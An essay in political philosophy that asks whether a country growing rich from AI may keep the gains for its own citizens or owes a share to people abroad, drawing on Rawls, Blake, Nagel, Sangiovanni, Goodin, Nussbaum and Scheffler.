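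Public research could support either side of this question. American taxpayers paid for much of it, and so did others, including Canadians, whose government supported research on neural networks when few people thought it promising. The researchers published their results for anyone to use. The producing country can point out that everyone had the same papers and only some countries used them, but a country without enough electricity could not have done much with them.

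Together, these inputs support a larger share for the producing country but undermine a claim to all of the wealth. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh could accept that, and Miller might too if the rest of the world had its basic needs met and received fair terms.

Rawls's example also differs from the AI case because his leisurely country loses nothing when its neighbour gets rich. An AI system that takes over the work of a call centre in Manila leaves people there poorer. Competition often does this, and few people think that carmakers owed compensation to foreign carriage makers. Still, when a country loses its main source of office jobs, that is not simply the result of its own choices.

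### Whose choice was it?

Even where a country chose well, not all of its citizens made the choice. Miller gives two explanations of how people can share responsibility for what a group does. They may have the same aims and outlook, or they may take part in a cooperative scheme that treats them fairly and benefits them, even when they lose a vote. A member of a farming cooperative who voted against buying a tractor still shares in the profits from it. *Collective responsibility and national responsibility* (2008) rejects the explanation based on a common outlook and accepts the one based on cooperation, but finds it of little help with nations.

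Americans disagree sharply about AI, so they don't share an outlook that could make it their joint project. Cooperation is a more promising basis for the dividend, because people who pay taxes and obey the law help to keep up the universities and courts that AI companies need. But cooperation, like contribution, would give a visiting engineer a stronger claim than a citizen who has lived abroad since childhood.

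Much of what made American AI possible also came from earlier generations. Miller thinks that members of a nation can inherit responsibility along with the benefits they accept from the past. Sanklecha (2016), in *David Miller on Inherited National Responsibility*, doubts this, arguing that in one sense of "accept" people can't really accept a national inheritance, while in another sense they can, but the theory then conflicts with an important intuition about responsibility. A similar doubt applies to credit for past success, since a baby born in Ohio today did no more to build Silicon Valley than a baby born in Freetown.

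Tan raises the same problem about poor countries. Many of their citizens had no say in the policies that kept them poor, either because they could not vote or because the decisions were made before their time. He follows Beitz in comparing them to children who are poor because their parents made bad decisions, and whom nobody blames for it. Tan also thinks that Rawls puts too much weight on domestic causes, because trade practices and international law affect which policies a poor country can adopt and how well they work.

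Rawls's example also creates a difficulty within countries. In Mises Review's *Rawls Unravels Himself* (2000), the libertarian critic David Gordon asks why the reasoning should apply only between countries. If an industrious country may keep its gains once its neighbours can manage for themselves, an industrious person should be able to do the same once fellow citizens have what they need. Gordon welcomes that conclusion because he opposes redistribution at home too. But it is a serious problem for a government that wants to tax AI companies and pay every citizen an equal dividend, because the companies' owners could refuse to pay the citizens with the same argument that the government uses against the farmer.

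To keep the dividend and turn the farmer away, the government needs a reason why inequality among its citizens is unjust when the same inequality across a border is not. Rawls thought there was one, because citizens live under the same basic institutions, which shape their lives from birth.

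## Is equality owed only among people who share a state?

Philosophers since Rawls have generalized this reason into the position that people owe one another equality only if they live under the same state. On this view, people owe foreigners help but not equal shares.

The state-based view doesn't depend on loyalty. When East and West Germany became one state in October 1990, people in Leipzig and Munich came under the same government, courts and tax system. On this view, West Germans had until then owed people in Leipzig no more than they owed people in Warsaw. Now they had to justify the income gap between Munich and Leipzig, whether or not they felt anything for the people in Leipzig. A West German nationalist, by contrast, could believe that East Germans had been compatriots all along.

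A thought experiment in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes it attractive to think that equality matters only between people who already have some relationship. Suppose the world were perfectly just, and the island of Atlantis then rose from the sea, with every Atlantean owning a few diamonds that made them much richer than the average person. Few people would say that the Atlanteans must share the diamonds until everyone is equal.

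The philosopher Simon Caney replies with a case of two societies that know about each other but have no contact. Two people, one from each, have the same abilities and needs and work equally hard, yet one is far richer, and Caney can't see what entitles her to more. His case is persuasive partly because one of the societies is extremely poor, and even people who reject global equality think that need is a reason to help. Everyone in Atlantis has enough, so that case better separates inequality from poverty.

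If equality does depend on a relationship, defenders of the state-based view have to say which feature of sharing a state creates the duty. Three of them have given different answers, and AI makes each one harder to defend.

### Being forced to obey

Michael Blake, in *Distributive Justice, State Coercion, and Autonomy* (2001), ties the duty of equality to state coercion. He starts from autonomy, people's ability to direct their own lives. A state interferes with autonomy whenever it threatens people with fines or prison. But nobody could plan a life without law, because contracts and savings would not be safe. Since the state can't stop coercing people, it has to justify the coercion to each of them.

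Blake thinks this justification must cover inequality. The law determines who owns what and which contracts are valid, and those rules help make some people rich and others poor. The poorest could reasonably accept them only if the state cared how much less they had than others, as well as whether they had enough. The state does not impose its property law on foreigners, so it doesn't owe them the same concern.

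Blake's argument gives the government the reason it needed to claim part of the AI companies' profits from their owners. The owners keep those profits because courts enforce patents and shareholdings against everyone, including the retired citizen, who can ask why rules that bind her should leave them with all of the money. But the same reasoning applies to the engineer on a temporary visa, who must obey the law from the day she lands, so it supports a dividend for residents, not just citizens.

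In *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion*, Abizadeh (2007) objects that states routinely coerce foreigners by keeping them out. People sell everything they own and risk their lives to get past border guards. If coercion creates a duty to care about inequality, rich countries already have that duty to the people they turn away.

Blake anticipated this objection. He holds that different kinds of coercion need different justifications, so a state might owe a migrant a good reason for refusing her entry without owing her an equal income. Abizadeh asks what makes domestic coercion different. The difference can't be its effect on people's lives, because borders affect those enormously too. It also can't be that domestic coercion follows the rule of law while foreigners face the decisions of officials, since a state would then owe foreigners less because it treated them worse. The most promising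 difference is that property and contract law set the terms on which people work and trade, but borders also set those terms, including for migrant workers.

Blake's argument also has a logical gap. It shows at most that coercion is enough to create a duty of equality, but his conclusion about foreigners follows only if nothing else can create one. Similarly, rain is enough to make a street wet, but a street can also be wet because a pipe has burst.

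Suppose a university in Nairobi orders advanced AI chips and the American government refuses the seller a licence, as it already does for some Chinese buyers. Ordinarily, a refusal to sell isn't coercion. A baker who closes early doesn't coerce a hungry customer. But if the baker wants to sell and a police officer stops him, the officer threatens only the baker but also deprives the customer of bread. Some American chip rules go further and bind foreign companies whose products rely on American technology, so the threat falls directly on people outside the United States. Similarly, a company that decides not to offer its model in Kenya coerces nobody, but a government that forbids the sale uses force to remove an option Kenyans would have had.

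So chip rules coerce at least some foreigners, but it doesn't follow that the United States owes the university's staff an equal share of its AI gains. It seems instead to owe them a reason for refusing the licence that they could accept, such as a real danger that the chips would end up in a weapons programme. If it has no such reason, it should grant the licence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks about unfair trade rules, it is hard to see why anyone would need a principle of equality to recognise this kind of wrong.

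This reply works well for a single rule but less well for a whole system of rules. If one government's licences decided which countries could have a modern economy, they would play roughly the role globally that property law plays within a country. By Blake's own reasoning, that government would then have to justify the resulting inequality to everyone its rules affected. Existing chip rules fall well short of this, but the gap depends on how important AI becomes and how many countries can make their own chips.

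### Obeying laws made in one's own name

Thomas Nagel, in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), adds the condition that the state must make the law in the name of the people who have to obey it. Chip rules would rarely meet this condition. A citizen who voted against a tax is still supposed to accept it as partly her own decision. Because she is a joint author of the system as well as subject to it, she can demand to know why it leaves her worse off than others. Nagel accepts that states force foreigners to stay out, but he thinks states owe foreigners no justification of this kind because they don't ask them to accept the rules as their own.

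Abizadeh finds it perverse that, on Nagel's view, a tyrant who claims to govern on behalf of the people would owe them justice, while one who rules by naked force would not. Colonial rule is an awkward case for Nagel because colonised people had little say in their laws. He replies that colonial rulers did, in a sense, impose the law in their subjects' name, because they expected them to uphold it and claimed to serve their interests. Abizadeh answers that however broadly Nagel interprets this condition, some people must fall outside it, and they will be the ones whom rulers treat most like slaves.

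Slaves have much worse things to complain about than inequality, and Nagel condemns those things too, as a defender could point out. But it would still be odd if a slaveholder took on a duty of equality by beginning to consult slaves he had previously ignored. A. J. Julius, in *Nagel's Atlas* (2006), would widen the condition so that the need for justification arises from various ways in which people co-opt one another, not only from shared membership of a state. This brings in many foreigners, but it leaves unclear which kinds of co-option count and why someone who uses plain force should be exempt.

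The other main reply to Nagel is Cohen and Sabel's *Extra rempublicam nulla justitia?* (2006), whose title comes from the old maxim that there is no justice outside the state. Cohen and Sabel separate two claims that are easily confused. Weak statism is the view that full equality applies only within states. Strong statism, which they attribute to Nagel, is the view that without a state people owe each other nothing beyond basic humanitarian duties. Someone could accept weak statism and still think that international bodies have to treat people fairly.

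Cohen and Sabel's main example is the World Trade Organization. Its members must accept its rules as a package, and a government that left would lose access to the markets its people depend on. Cohen and Sabel conclude that the organisation in effect makes rules for the citizens of its member states, and that it owes them more than charity but less than equality. It owes them what Cohen and Sabel call inclusion, which means giving their interests real weight when it makes the rules.

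AI could put people in a similar position. Suppose the farmer's country runs its clinics and tax offices on an American AI system, and the American government orders the company to withdraw it. The order changes her life, though she had no part in it. On Nagel's view, nobody owes her a justification, because nobody made the decision in her name. This seems backwards, since her complaint is that she had no say.

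Nagel's condition also oddly implies that a government wanting to avoid obligations would do better to refuse trade than to set terms for it. If the United States refused to sell chips to the farmer's country, it would take on no duty of justice to her. If it sold them on condition that her government adopt American rules and enforce them with its own police, she would have to uphold laws written abroad. That is close to Nagel's account of colonial rule, which he thinks does create duties of justice.

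Cohen and Sabel's question of whether her country could realistically leave is more useful here. At present it often could. Its clinics could switch to a downloadable Chinese model, though they would spend some money and perhaps lose some quality. Leaving is much harder if a country also needs a steady supply of the newest chips, nearly all of which come from one company. The comparison with the World Trade Organization therefore fits chips better than models, though it would fit models better if the downloadable ones fell far behind.

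A government's power to shut down another country's clinics may matter even if the government never uses it. Philosophers in the republican tradition think that a person is unfree when someone else has unchecked power over her, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. They usually propose limiting such power, for example through a treaty that requires notice and a right of appeal, or by giving the clinics a copy of the system that they can run themselves. These measures would give the farmer more control, but not more money.

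### Keeping a society going together

In *Global Justice, Reciprocity, and the State* (2007), Andrea Sangiovanni argues that people owe each other equality because they jointly provide the goods everyone needs to plan and live a life, such as physical safety and a working system of property, rather than because the state coerces them. Heaney (2016), in *Revising Sangiovanni's reciprocity-based internationalism*, sets out the argument in steps. What people owe each other depends on how they are related. Those who provide these basic goods for one another owe each other a fair return, which means equality. Only people who share a state provide these goods for one another, so only they owe each other equality.

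A surgeon's career depends on thousands of people who pay their taxes, obey the law and keep contracts. Sangiovanni thinks this would be true even in a minimal state that paid only for courts, police and an army. The rich could not stay rich there unless the poor followed the rules, so giving the poor only those services would not be a fair return for their cooperation.

On Sangiovanni's view, people don't have to contribute equally to be owed equality, so he avoids the problem the knowledge argument had with paying people according to contribution. The retired citizen has a claim to the AI dividend because she has obeyed the law and paid her taxes, even if she did nothing for AI. The visiting engineer has a claim for the same reason. The claim of someone too severely disabled to do either is harder to explain, though Sangiovanni stresses that many disabled people contribute as much as anyone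 and are still excluded.

He argues that international institutions can't provide these basic goods on their own, because they depend on states for the money and administration needed to keep a society going. He allows for intermediate cases such as the European Union, whose members share more institutions than most countries do. They owe each other more than they owe outsiders, but less than fellow citizens owe one another.

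Abizadeh argues that people can demand equality before they have shared institutions. Suppose two villages draw water from the same river with no agreement between them, and the upstream village takes nearly all of it. It would be strange for the upstream villagers to say they owe the others nothing because there is no water board, since justice requires them to set one up. Abizadeh thinks the same is true of the world economy. Where people interact and could have fair shared institutions, the lack of them is part of the injustice. If full institutions aren't possible, people should still do what they can with weaker ones.

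This seems right, but it may show less than Abizadeh wants. The upstream village owes its neighbours a fair share of the water, but it's less obvious that it owes them equal houses. What people owe each other may depend on how much of life they share, and countries that trade with each other share much less than fellow citizens do.

AI supply chains are a good test because they cross so many borders. On Sangiovanni's view, their length hardly matters. A Taiwanese engineer who makes chips for an American company provides something valuable, but she doesn't help keep American streets safe or courts running. Long before AI, Brian Barry remarked that the spice trade did not unite East and West in a single cooperative enterprise. He thought trade requires only that each side get a fair return for what it supplies. Abizadeh replies that nobody can tell what a fair return is if background conditions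 are unfair. Rawls himself argued that many separate deals, each fair, can gradually leave some people too weak to bargain.

Heaney accepts Sangiovanni's principle but disputes his facts. He argues that foreign ownership of capital and some kinds of trade already involve reciprocity across borders. This argument could apply to AI. An American company's data centre in Ireland is safe because Irish people pay for the police and obey the law, so shareholders in California depend on them much as they depend on Californians. If obeying the law counts as a contribution in California, it should count in Ireland too.

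Heaney says the relationships he has in mind are fairly narrow, and in the AI case they would help some countries much more than others. The Irish would have a claim to some of the income from data centres in Ireland, which their government could collect as tax. The farmer would have a weaker claim if her country hosted no data centres, but she would still have some claim if the company sold services there and relied on local courts to enforce its contracts.

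Sangiovanni's principle extends to any public goods that international bodies come to provide themselves. If thirty countries jointly paid for an AI system, as European countries did for the CERN physics laboratory, and came to rely on it for basic services, they would owe each other a fair share of what it produced.

### Facing the same dangers

*States of Risk* (2007) argues that people have reason to favour their compatriots because they share risks. The same government could abuse them, the same bad election result could ruin them, and the same social pressure to conform could crush them, so they have reason to take one another's interests seriously. The paper rejects coercion as the explanation because coercion doesn't stop at national borders, which is Abizadeh's objection to Blake, and it holds that mutual benefit doesn't explain the preference either.

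On this account, citizens of an AI-rich country have a special stake in each other because their own government could use the technology to watch or manipulate them. A dividend could be one way to ensure none of them is too poor to resist.

But AI may also spread one country's political risks to others. The farmer can't vote in American elections, yet their results could determine whether AI systems go into weapons aimed at her country or whether her clinic keeps its software. Americans, by contrast, face little danger from her government's choices. She doesn't share the special tie if it requires people to face risks together, but if it requires only that they face risks from the same government, it now includes many people in other countries.

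The shared-risk account also includes a demanding duty to help other societies. People everywhere face the risk that their state will fail or turn on them, and the risk is greater in poor or badly governed countries.

### What rich countries would still owe

None of these philosophers thinks that an AI-rich state may ignore the farmer. Nagel requires the least. He accepts duties to prevent starvation, assault and murder wherever they occur, but as duties of humanity rather than justice. They would require an AI-rich state to help during a famine or an epidemic, with its technology if that worked best, but not to pay for the farmer's children to learn algebra.

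Blake sets a higher minimum because he thinks everyone, not only citizens, has a claim to the conditions of an autonomous life. He thinks rich countries should help states that can't secure those conditions for their people, and should not undermine democracy abroad. For the farmer, that could mean schools and a working government as well as food. The minimum also limits what AI companies may sell. A state that let its companies supply a dictator with surveillance systems would violate it, however much aid the state sent.

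Sangiovanni, as well as Cohen and Sabel, would add duties that grow with the institutions countries share. For instance, an international body that set rules for AI would have to give weight to the interests of people in countries that use the technology but don't develop it.

A fixed minimum takes a smaller fraction of a government's money as that money grows. If the government's $100 billion in AI money grew to $1 trillion, and its share of the minimum still cost $10 billion, it would owe a hundredth of the money instead of a tenth. Cheap medical advice and tutoring from AI might also reduce that cost. Under global equality, by contrast, the amount owed abroad would rise with the gains.

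AI could raise the cost to rich countries in two ways. New wealth would make it harder for a government that now pays much less than it should to say that it can't afford its share. AI could also push countries below the minimum. If the Philippines lost its call centre industry and could no longer pay for its hospitals, even Nagel would think that richer countries had to help people who would otherwise die. But he would ask only whether those people were in desperate need, not whether American companies had caused that need by taking over the work.

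## Is favouring compatriots only a way of serving everyone?

Blake, Nagel and Sangiovanni each look for something about sharing a state that makes citizens owe one another more than they owe foreigners. Goodin thinks nothing does, and that citizenship only settles which state has to carry out the duties everyone already owes to everyone. He starts from the fact that states are often allowed to treat their own citizens worse than foreigners.

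A government can draft a citizen who lives in Paris into its army, but not a visiting French tourist. It can tax the citizen's French salary, but not her French neighbour's. It can let factory fumes harm a town inside its borders, while international law forbids it to harm a town across the border in the same way. When Goodin was writing, American law capped a nuclear reactor operator's liability for an accident at $560 million. If a reactor near Detroit had melted down, the cap would have bound people in Detroit but not Canadians. A government's cap on AI companies' liability would likewise bind its own people but not those in other countries.

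Most people think of associative duties as ordinary duties made stronger. It is wrong to let a stranger starve, and worse to let a sister starve. If citizenship worked like that, a government would have to take more care not to pollute its own citizens' air than foreigners' air, but governments are not usually thought to have this duty. One reply is that citizenship is like membership of a club, whose members accept burdens in return for benefits. But such a club would admit visiting foreign engineers who contribute and expel citizens too disabled ever to contribute.

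On Goodin's account, each state is responsible for looking after certain people and may ask them for the sacrifices this requires. It may not ask foreigners, because they are another state's responsibility. Dividing the work this way helps everyone, just as a defendant does better with one lawyer who knows the case than with a different lawyer at every hearing.

The examples are good evidence that citizenship does not simply strengthen ordinary duties, but weaker evidence that it is only a division of labour. A mother can make her son wash the dishes but not the friend he invited to dinner, yet this does not show that she has merely been assigned responsibility for her son.

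### When a state can't do its job

If a clerk forgets to assign a hospital patient to a doctor, every doctor in the hospital becomes responsible for that patient. Goodin thinks all states are responsible in the same way for refugees, and for anyone whose own state is unwilling or unable to protect them.

Suppose a country of 40 million people has no AI industry. Its government raises $20 billion a year, mostly from taxes on wages, and spends $16 billion of that on clinics, schools and police. Foreign AI systems then take over much of the country's office work, and revenue falls to $12 billion.

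The government is still the first to be responsible for its citizens, but it has lost much of the money it needs to look after them. It has to cut everything else before asking for help, and even then it is $4 billion short. It can't tax the AI company's worldwide profits, because a state can tax its own citizens wherever they are but can't tax foreigners living abroad on what they earn there. It can try to tax the company's local sales, but as Irwin and colleagues noted, multinationals are good at moving profits to low-tax countries.

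Goodin proposes moving resources to states that have too little for the people in their care. He says this follows from the purpose of the division of labour and needs no special theory of justice. If a beach's owners sell the lifeguard's boat, they can't keep relying on her to reach swimmers far from shore.

The capable states jointly owe the missing $4 billion, and Goodin gives no formula for dividing it. If they shared it by national income, a country with a quarter of their combined income would pay $1 billion. Some of the others might refuse to pay, and philosophers disagree about whether a country that has paid its own share must then pay theirs too. The case for doing so is strongest when people would otherwise die.

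Until someone fills the gap, the rich country also loses some of its right to put its own people first. A government may bargain hard for its citizens only if everyone else has a capable government to bargain for them, just as a lawyer may fight hard for a client because the other side has a lawyer too. A dividend that used up the money needed to fill the gap would therefore be wrong, even if every citizen voted for it.

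A global egalitarian could accept every step of this and still think the gap is far more than $4 billion. Goodin's argument is about who has to carry out general duties, not how much those duties require. If they require only a global minimum, the help stops when the poorer government can pay for basic services again.

Goodin also says that a failing state should be "reconstituted or assisted", and critics pointed out that a poor state might then volunteer to become a rich one's colony. With AI, a foreign government could offer a mild version of this by running the country's clinics and tax offices on its own systems. Goodin replied that his view would support colonisation only if the people had no strong interest in governing themselves and the colonial power actually looked after them. He thinks the idea repels us because we doubt that both conditions would hold. A foreign government that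 answers only to its own voters would have trouble convincing anyone that it would look after another country's people.

### Nussbaum's change of mind

In her 1994 essay, Nussbaum expected politics, like parenting, to go badly if everyone felt equally responsible for everyone else. She thought the most compelling justification for giving special care to one's own surroundings was that it benefits everyone.

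Fourteen years later, in *Toward a globally sensitive patriotism*, Nussbaum (2008) dropped her tentative view that particular obligations derive from universal ones and that duties to humanity always come first. One reason is that many religious and secular people value particular loves for their own sake, and a decent society can't base its political principles on a theory that implies they are mistaken. The other is that reading the Stoic emperor Marcus Aurelius persuaded her that most people would find life empty without particular attachments. She now recommends going back and forth, accepting some strong duties to humanity and then asking how far we may devote ourselves to the people and places we love.

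Her case for patriotism, however, still rests mostly on its benefits to people everywhere. She argues that democratic nation-states are good for all human beings because they give people a say in the institutions that shape their lives. These states can't remain stable unless citizens feel attached to them, and families or cities can't supply the right kind of attachment. Citizens need this attachment even more when they take on something costly, such as redistribution at home or generous foreign aid. So she concludes that nations should encourage it, in a "purified" form that doesn't rank one's own country above others. Goodin could accept all of this without giving compatriots any independent moral weight.

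On this argument, love of country might get a rich country's voters to pay the $1 billion. But national feeling can also make people less willing to see what they owe. Erez and Laborde, in *Cosmopolitan Patriotism as a Civic Ideal*, cite a 1998 psychological study suggesting that people who identify strongly with a group look harder for ways to deny that it did anything wrong.

Some of Nussbaum's critics think she came to expect too much of nations. Sager (2020), reviewing her 2019 book *The Cosmopolitan Tradition*, questions its reliance on the nation-state as the place to pursue cosmopolitan goals. Erez's review of the book points out that she is sceptical of both foreign aid and international human rights law, which leaves few ways to help people whose own state fails them.

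### Patriotism as a duty of justice

Two other ways of reconciling patriotism with equal concern for everyone don't rest on efficiency. Kleingeld (2000) argues in *Kantian Patriotism* that citizens of a just state have a duty to take part in its political life. Kant held that nobody's freedom is safe without a just state, so everyone has a duty to promote such states. That doesn't yet explain why an American should pay special attention to the United States when other countries need just institutions more. An institution can serve everyone well without anyone being obliged to support it.

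Kleingeld answers that a democracy, unlike a bakery, consists partly of what its citizens do. Foreigners can send money or advice, but only citizens can govern it together. One citizen's neglect won't bring a democracy down, but her argument doesn't require that it would. She argues that it makes no sense to promote democracies everywhere while refusing, as a matter of policy, to do what every democracy needs from its citizens.

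This is a good argument for voting, but it gives little support to a citizens-only dividend. The duty covers keeping the state solvent, its schools decent and its democracy working. If AI destroyed so many American jobs that the government could barely fund its courts and schools, citizens would have good reason to spend part of the AI gains on them. Once those institutions were secure, the duty would give no reason to add to anyone's income. It also doesn't permit citizens to help only each other, or to exploit the weaker bargaining position of poorer countries in trade. And it gives citizens of the farmer's country the same reason to support their own democracy, so a rich country that undermined that democracy would be attacking something it claims to value.

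Erez and Laborde start from the republican idea that freedom means not being subject to unchecked power. Their patriot loves her country mainly for protecting that freedom, and is ready to criticise it when it fails. They argue that, for the same reason, she must also care about domination elsewhere.

Companies that can easily move their profits threaten a patriot's own country, because they play governments off against each other and may leave a state that raises its taxes alone. A patriot who wants her country to set its own policies therefore needs other countries to cooperate. For AI, this gives a citizen of the Philippines a strong reason to support international cooperation, but it gives a weaker one to an American, whose country is home to the AI companies.

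Erez and Laborde's patriot must also oppose her own state's domination of foreigners, partly because such domination tends to spread to citizens. Erez and Laborde point to governments that first used surveillance on foreigners and then turned it on their own people. For that reason, an American might worry about AI surveillance systems tested abroad. The political philosopher Shmuel Nili objects that the link isn't necessary, since a society could support slavery abroad with no visible effect at home. Erez and Laborde reply that, historically, the damage has usually spread. Their patriot also opposes such domination because she feels responsible for what her country does in her name, whether or not the damage spreads.

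Finally, she has reason to oppose domination even where her country isn't involved. Erez and Laborde's example is the International Brigades, the foreign volunteers who fought fascism in the Spanish Civil War. This motive is the least self-interested of the three and probably the hardest to spread.

The republican view asks for less equality abroad than at home. It holds that everyone should have human rights, enough to live on, and a state that others can't dominate, while citizens work out fuller equality among themselves. Inequality between countries matters when it gives one country power over another. A rich country could therefore keep a large dividend, but not an unchecked power to switch off the farmer's clinic.

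### Do people really care about compatriots for this reason?

When a river floods, people send blankets to the other end of the country because the victims are their own people. Hardly anyone thinks about how the world has divided its responsibilities. *Spheres of Affection*, a Boston Review reply to Nussbaum's 1994 essay, makes the related complaint that nobody has ever offered its writer world citizenship or explained its benefits and obligations.

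Goodin can answer that what justifies a duty need not be what motivates people to fulfil it. A nurse may come to love a patient whom the ward rota happened to assign her, but the patient is still her responsibility because of the rota. Beitz draws a similar distinction in Boston Review's *Patriotism for Cosmopolitans*, treating cosmopolitanism as a question of moral principle and patriotism as a question of how people see themselves. Kleingeld adds that showing where a special duty comes from doesn't make it less important, just as an argument's conclusion doesn't matter less than its premises.

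Strong feelings can also be wrong. Singer (2004), in *Outsiders*, quotes the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's list of the people his contemporaries thought they should favour. It runs from parents and children through friends and neighbours to fellow-countrymen and then, "perhaps", to people of one's own race. Few readers today would defend that last entry, so feeling these ties isn't enough to justify them.

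But the objection has a harder version. The nurse who hands her patients to a colleague at the end of her shift has no reason to feel that she has abandoned them. If a government handed its citizens to a better-run state, many of them would feel betrayed, even if their lives improved. Goodin would count their wish to govern themselves among the interests at stake. People who think national ties matter in themselves would say that this leaves out the betrayal.

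### How much partiality is left?

In an unequal world, the instrumental account may justify very little partiality. Kleingeld observes that $100 can often feed many more people in a poor country than in the United States, so a government that only wanted to do the most good would send much of its money abroad. Boston Review's *Get Serious*, another reply to Nussbaum, objects that nobody can provide health care for the whole world, but Americans can at least try to provide it for Americans.

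Goodin doesn't ask one country to look after the whole world. In the earlier example, the rich country owed $1 billion, or 1% of a $100 billion dividend. If fifty countries were in the same trouble, it would owe $50 billion, half the dividend. So how much partiality he allows depends on how many states are failing and how many others pay.

Goodin also considers whether his view requires a well-off Swedish family to send all their food to starving people abroad, since the welfare state would feed their children if the parents didn't. He thinks it doesn't, because an important part of their duty is to press their government to act, and they need not do everything themselves.

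A defender of partiality can also argue from its effects. Boston Review's *Why Democracy Needs Patriotism* argues that a free society whose citizens are willing to share needs them to identify strongly with one another. If sending too much abroad weakened their willingness to pay for each other's hospitals, Goodin could count that against sending so much. But then the farmer's share would shrink whenever rich voters became less generous, which looks more like giving in to those voters than justifying what they do.

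### What if AI changes the facts?

Goodin's case for national responsibility rests on efficiency, so AI could weaken it. He argues for dividing the work partly because nobody can keep track of too many cases at once, but an AI system might follow millions of patients in dozens of countries. If a company in California could look after the farmer's health better than her own government could, it is less clear why her government should remain responsible for it.

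The facts could also favour more partiality. A government could use Goodin's reasoning to defend keeping its lead in AI if that lead actually protected the whole world.

Goodin expects facts to change and thinks the world should then reassign responsibilities. But he doesn't want officials to abandon their posts whenever they think someone else would do better, any more than he wants bathers to push past a competent lifeguard. Countries change tax rules and borders slowly, though, and AI could move a country's tax base within a few years, so its people might spend a long time under an assignment that everyone knew had stopped working.

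Kleingeld's argument would hold up better under such changes, because it concerns what a democracy is rather than who provides the best services. Nussbaum's 2008 essay also gives a reason not to hand the job to whoever is most efficient. She rejects replacing the nation-state with a world state, the United Nations, large charities or multinational companies, because people can't hold any of them to account well enough. The farmer can vote out a government that chooses a bad medical system, but not the company that makes it. This is a good reason for her government to keep control even if a foreign company supplies the service, but a much weaker one if she lives under a dictator, whom she can't vote out either.

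## Do national ties have moral weight of their own?

Citizens who would feel betrayed if their government handed them to a better-run state think that their tie to one another matters apart from any good it does the world. If they are right, a government has a reason to favor its citizens whether or not doing so is efficient. The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler gave the best-known argument that some ties matter in this way, and it is easiest to follow using the example of friendship.

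Scheffler thinks that valuing a relationship for its own sake means seeing it as a source of reasons to do things for the other person, and so of special responsibilities. If a man says he values his friendship with Ana for its own sake, but sees no more reason to visit her when she is ill than to visit anyone else on the ward, most people would say that he doesn't really value it. Anyone with good reason to value a relationship therefore has good reason to accept its responsibilities. A sceptic who rejects all these responsibilities would have to say that people have no good reason to value their friendships.

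Partiality toward friends does not require believing that they are worth more than other people. A father can think his son is worth no more than the boy next door and still owe his son more, because he is his father. Similarly, citizens who want to keep the AI dividend at home need not claim that they matter more than a farmer abroad.

Abizadeh and Gilabert (2008), in *Is There a Genuine Tension Between Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism and Special Responsibilities?*, set out the argument in steps, and much depends on the words "good reason". Scheffler himself gives the example of a woman who feels bound to honour her marriage to an abusive husband. She values the marriage but has no good reason to, so it gives her no special duty to him. Likewise, the fact that millions of people value their nations does not by itself show that national ties create special duties.

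Even if national ties give people reasons to favor one another, those reasons may not amount to duties. A commuter may treasure her morning chats with a man at the bus stop and have some reason to keep them up, but she doesn't wrong him if she starts cycling to work. If national ties are like that, a government is permitted to favor its citizens but doesn't owe them that preference.

### Which ties create duties?

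People have claimed special duties to neighbours, clan members, fellow trade unionists, teammates and even fellow gang members. Scheffler (1994), in *Families, Nations, and Strangers*, finds no obvious feature that all these ties share. People choose some of them and are born into others, and in some groups most members never meet. His explanation is that almost any group that matters to its members may seem to them to create duties. People who disapprove of a group, or can't see why it matters, will doubt the duties its members claim.

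David Miller proposed a test in 2005 for whether a group creates special duties. It does if belonging to the group is valuable in itself, the duties are essential to the relationship, and the group is not inherently unjust. Friendship passes, since people who never helped each other in trouble would hardly be friends. Regular passengers on the same train fail, because they can be friendly for years without owing each other more than ordinary courtesy.

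Miller thinks that nations pass this test. In a passage that Brighouse and Swift quote in *Legitimate partiality, parents and patriots*, he writes that people who deny the significance of their national identity miss a chance to see their lives as part of a project handed down through generations. They could help to decide its future and shape the land they live in. For example, a woman who votes to protect a forest that her great-grandparents' generation planted is taking part in a project much longer than her own life.

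Brighouse and Swift reply that most of this would be equally true of people who share a political system, and perhaps of everyone who shares the planet. They also point out that the value of belonging to a nation doesn't show that a government may favor its own nation when it spends money. If belonging is good for people, it is good for people everywhere, and a rich government could spend a billion dollars on its own national museums or on helping poorer countries save theirs.

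Some philosophers object that belonging to a nation can't impose duties on people who haven't accepted it, since nobody chooses where to be born. Lange calls this the voluntarist objection. The same reasoning would cancel the duties that most people think grown children have to their parents. The objection also has little bearing on the dividend, because it protects people from unchosen burdens and most citizens would be receiving money. Only the taxpayers who fund the payment could use it.

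### Nation, state and citizenship

A state is a set of institutions that governs a territory, and citizenship is legal membership of a state. A nation is a group of people who think they belong together, usually because of a common history or culture, and want to run their own affairs. "Compatriot" can mean a fellow citizen or a fellow national, and the choice of meaning affects who would get the money from AI.

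South Korea produced several of the notable AI models of 2025, so it might one day have an AI dividend to pay. If the reason for paying it were shared nationality, people in North Korea would have a claim, although they have never voted or paid tax in South Korea. So might families in Los Angeles who still think of themselves as part of the Korean nation. If the reason were a common life as citizens, neither group would have a claim, but a Vietnamese woman who had married a Korean and taken citizenship would. If the reason were living under the state's laws, a Nepali factory worker on a temporary permit would have a claim too.

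According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nationalism*, duties between citizens rest on reciprocity, much as Sangiovanni argues, while duties to fellow nationals come directly from a shared identity. National duties could still matter where citizens and nationals are the same people. They help to explain why a group may set up a scheme of mutual benefit that excludes outsiders, and they let its members share more generously than strict reciprocity would, by supporting people who will never be able to contribute in return.

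This gives severely disabled citizens a firmer claim than Sangiovanni's view did, but only if the nation regards them as its own. Immigrants often find it harder to identify with a national culture, and a government that justified the dividend by shared identity would struggle to explain why a newly naturalised citizen should get as much as anyone else. A government that justified it by citizenship would not have this problem.

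The distinction between national ties and shared citizenship is especially important in the United States, where most of the AI money is. McMahan (1997), in *The Limits of National Partiality*, notes that observers disagree about whether Americans are one nation with a culture of its own, one nation with many cultures, or several nations in one state. If they are several nations, national ties can't support a dividend for all Americans, though shared citizenship still could.

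### Doing good together

Defenders of nationality often compare a nation to a family. Brighouse and Swift think the comparison fails in two ways. Children are born helpless, and they benefit from knowing that particular adults are in charge of looking after them. Compatriots aren't responsible for each other in this way. Parents and children also usually love one another, while most compatriots have never met.

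Still, a nation's size can't settle whether its ties have moral weight, since trade unionists accept duties to members they will never meet. In *The Justification of National Partiality*, Hurka (1997) asks whether favouring one's nation is more like favouring one's family or one's race. In his view, partiality is a fitting response to a history of doing good or suffering together. He thinks it should be stronger the more closely people have interacted and the more good their relationship has produced.

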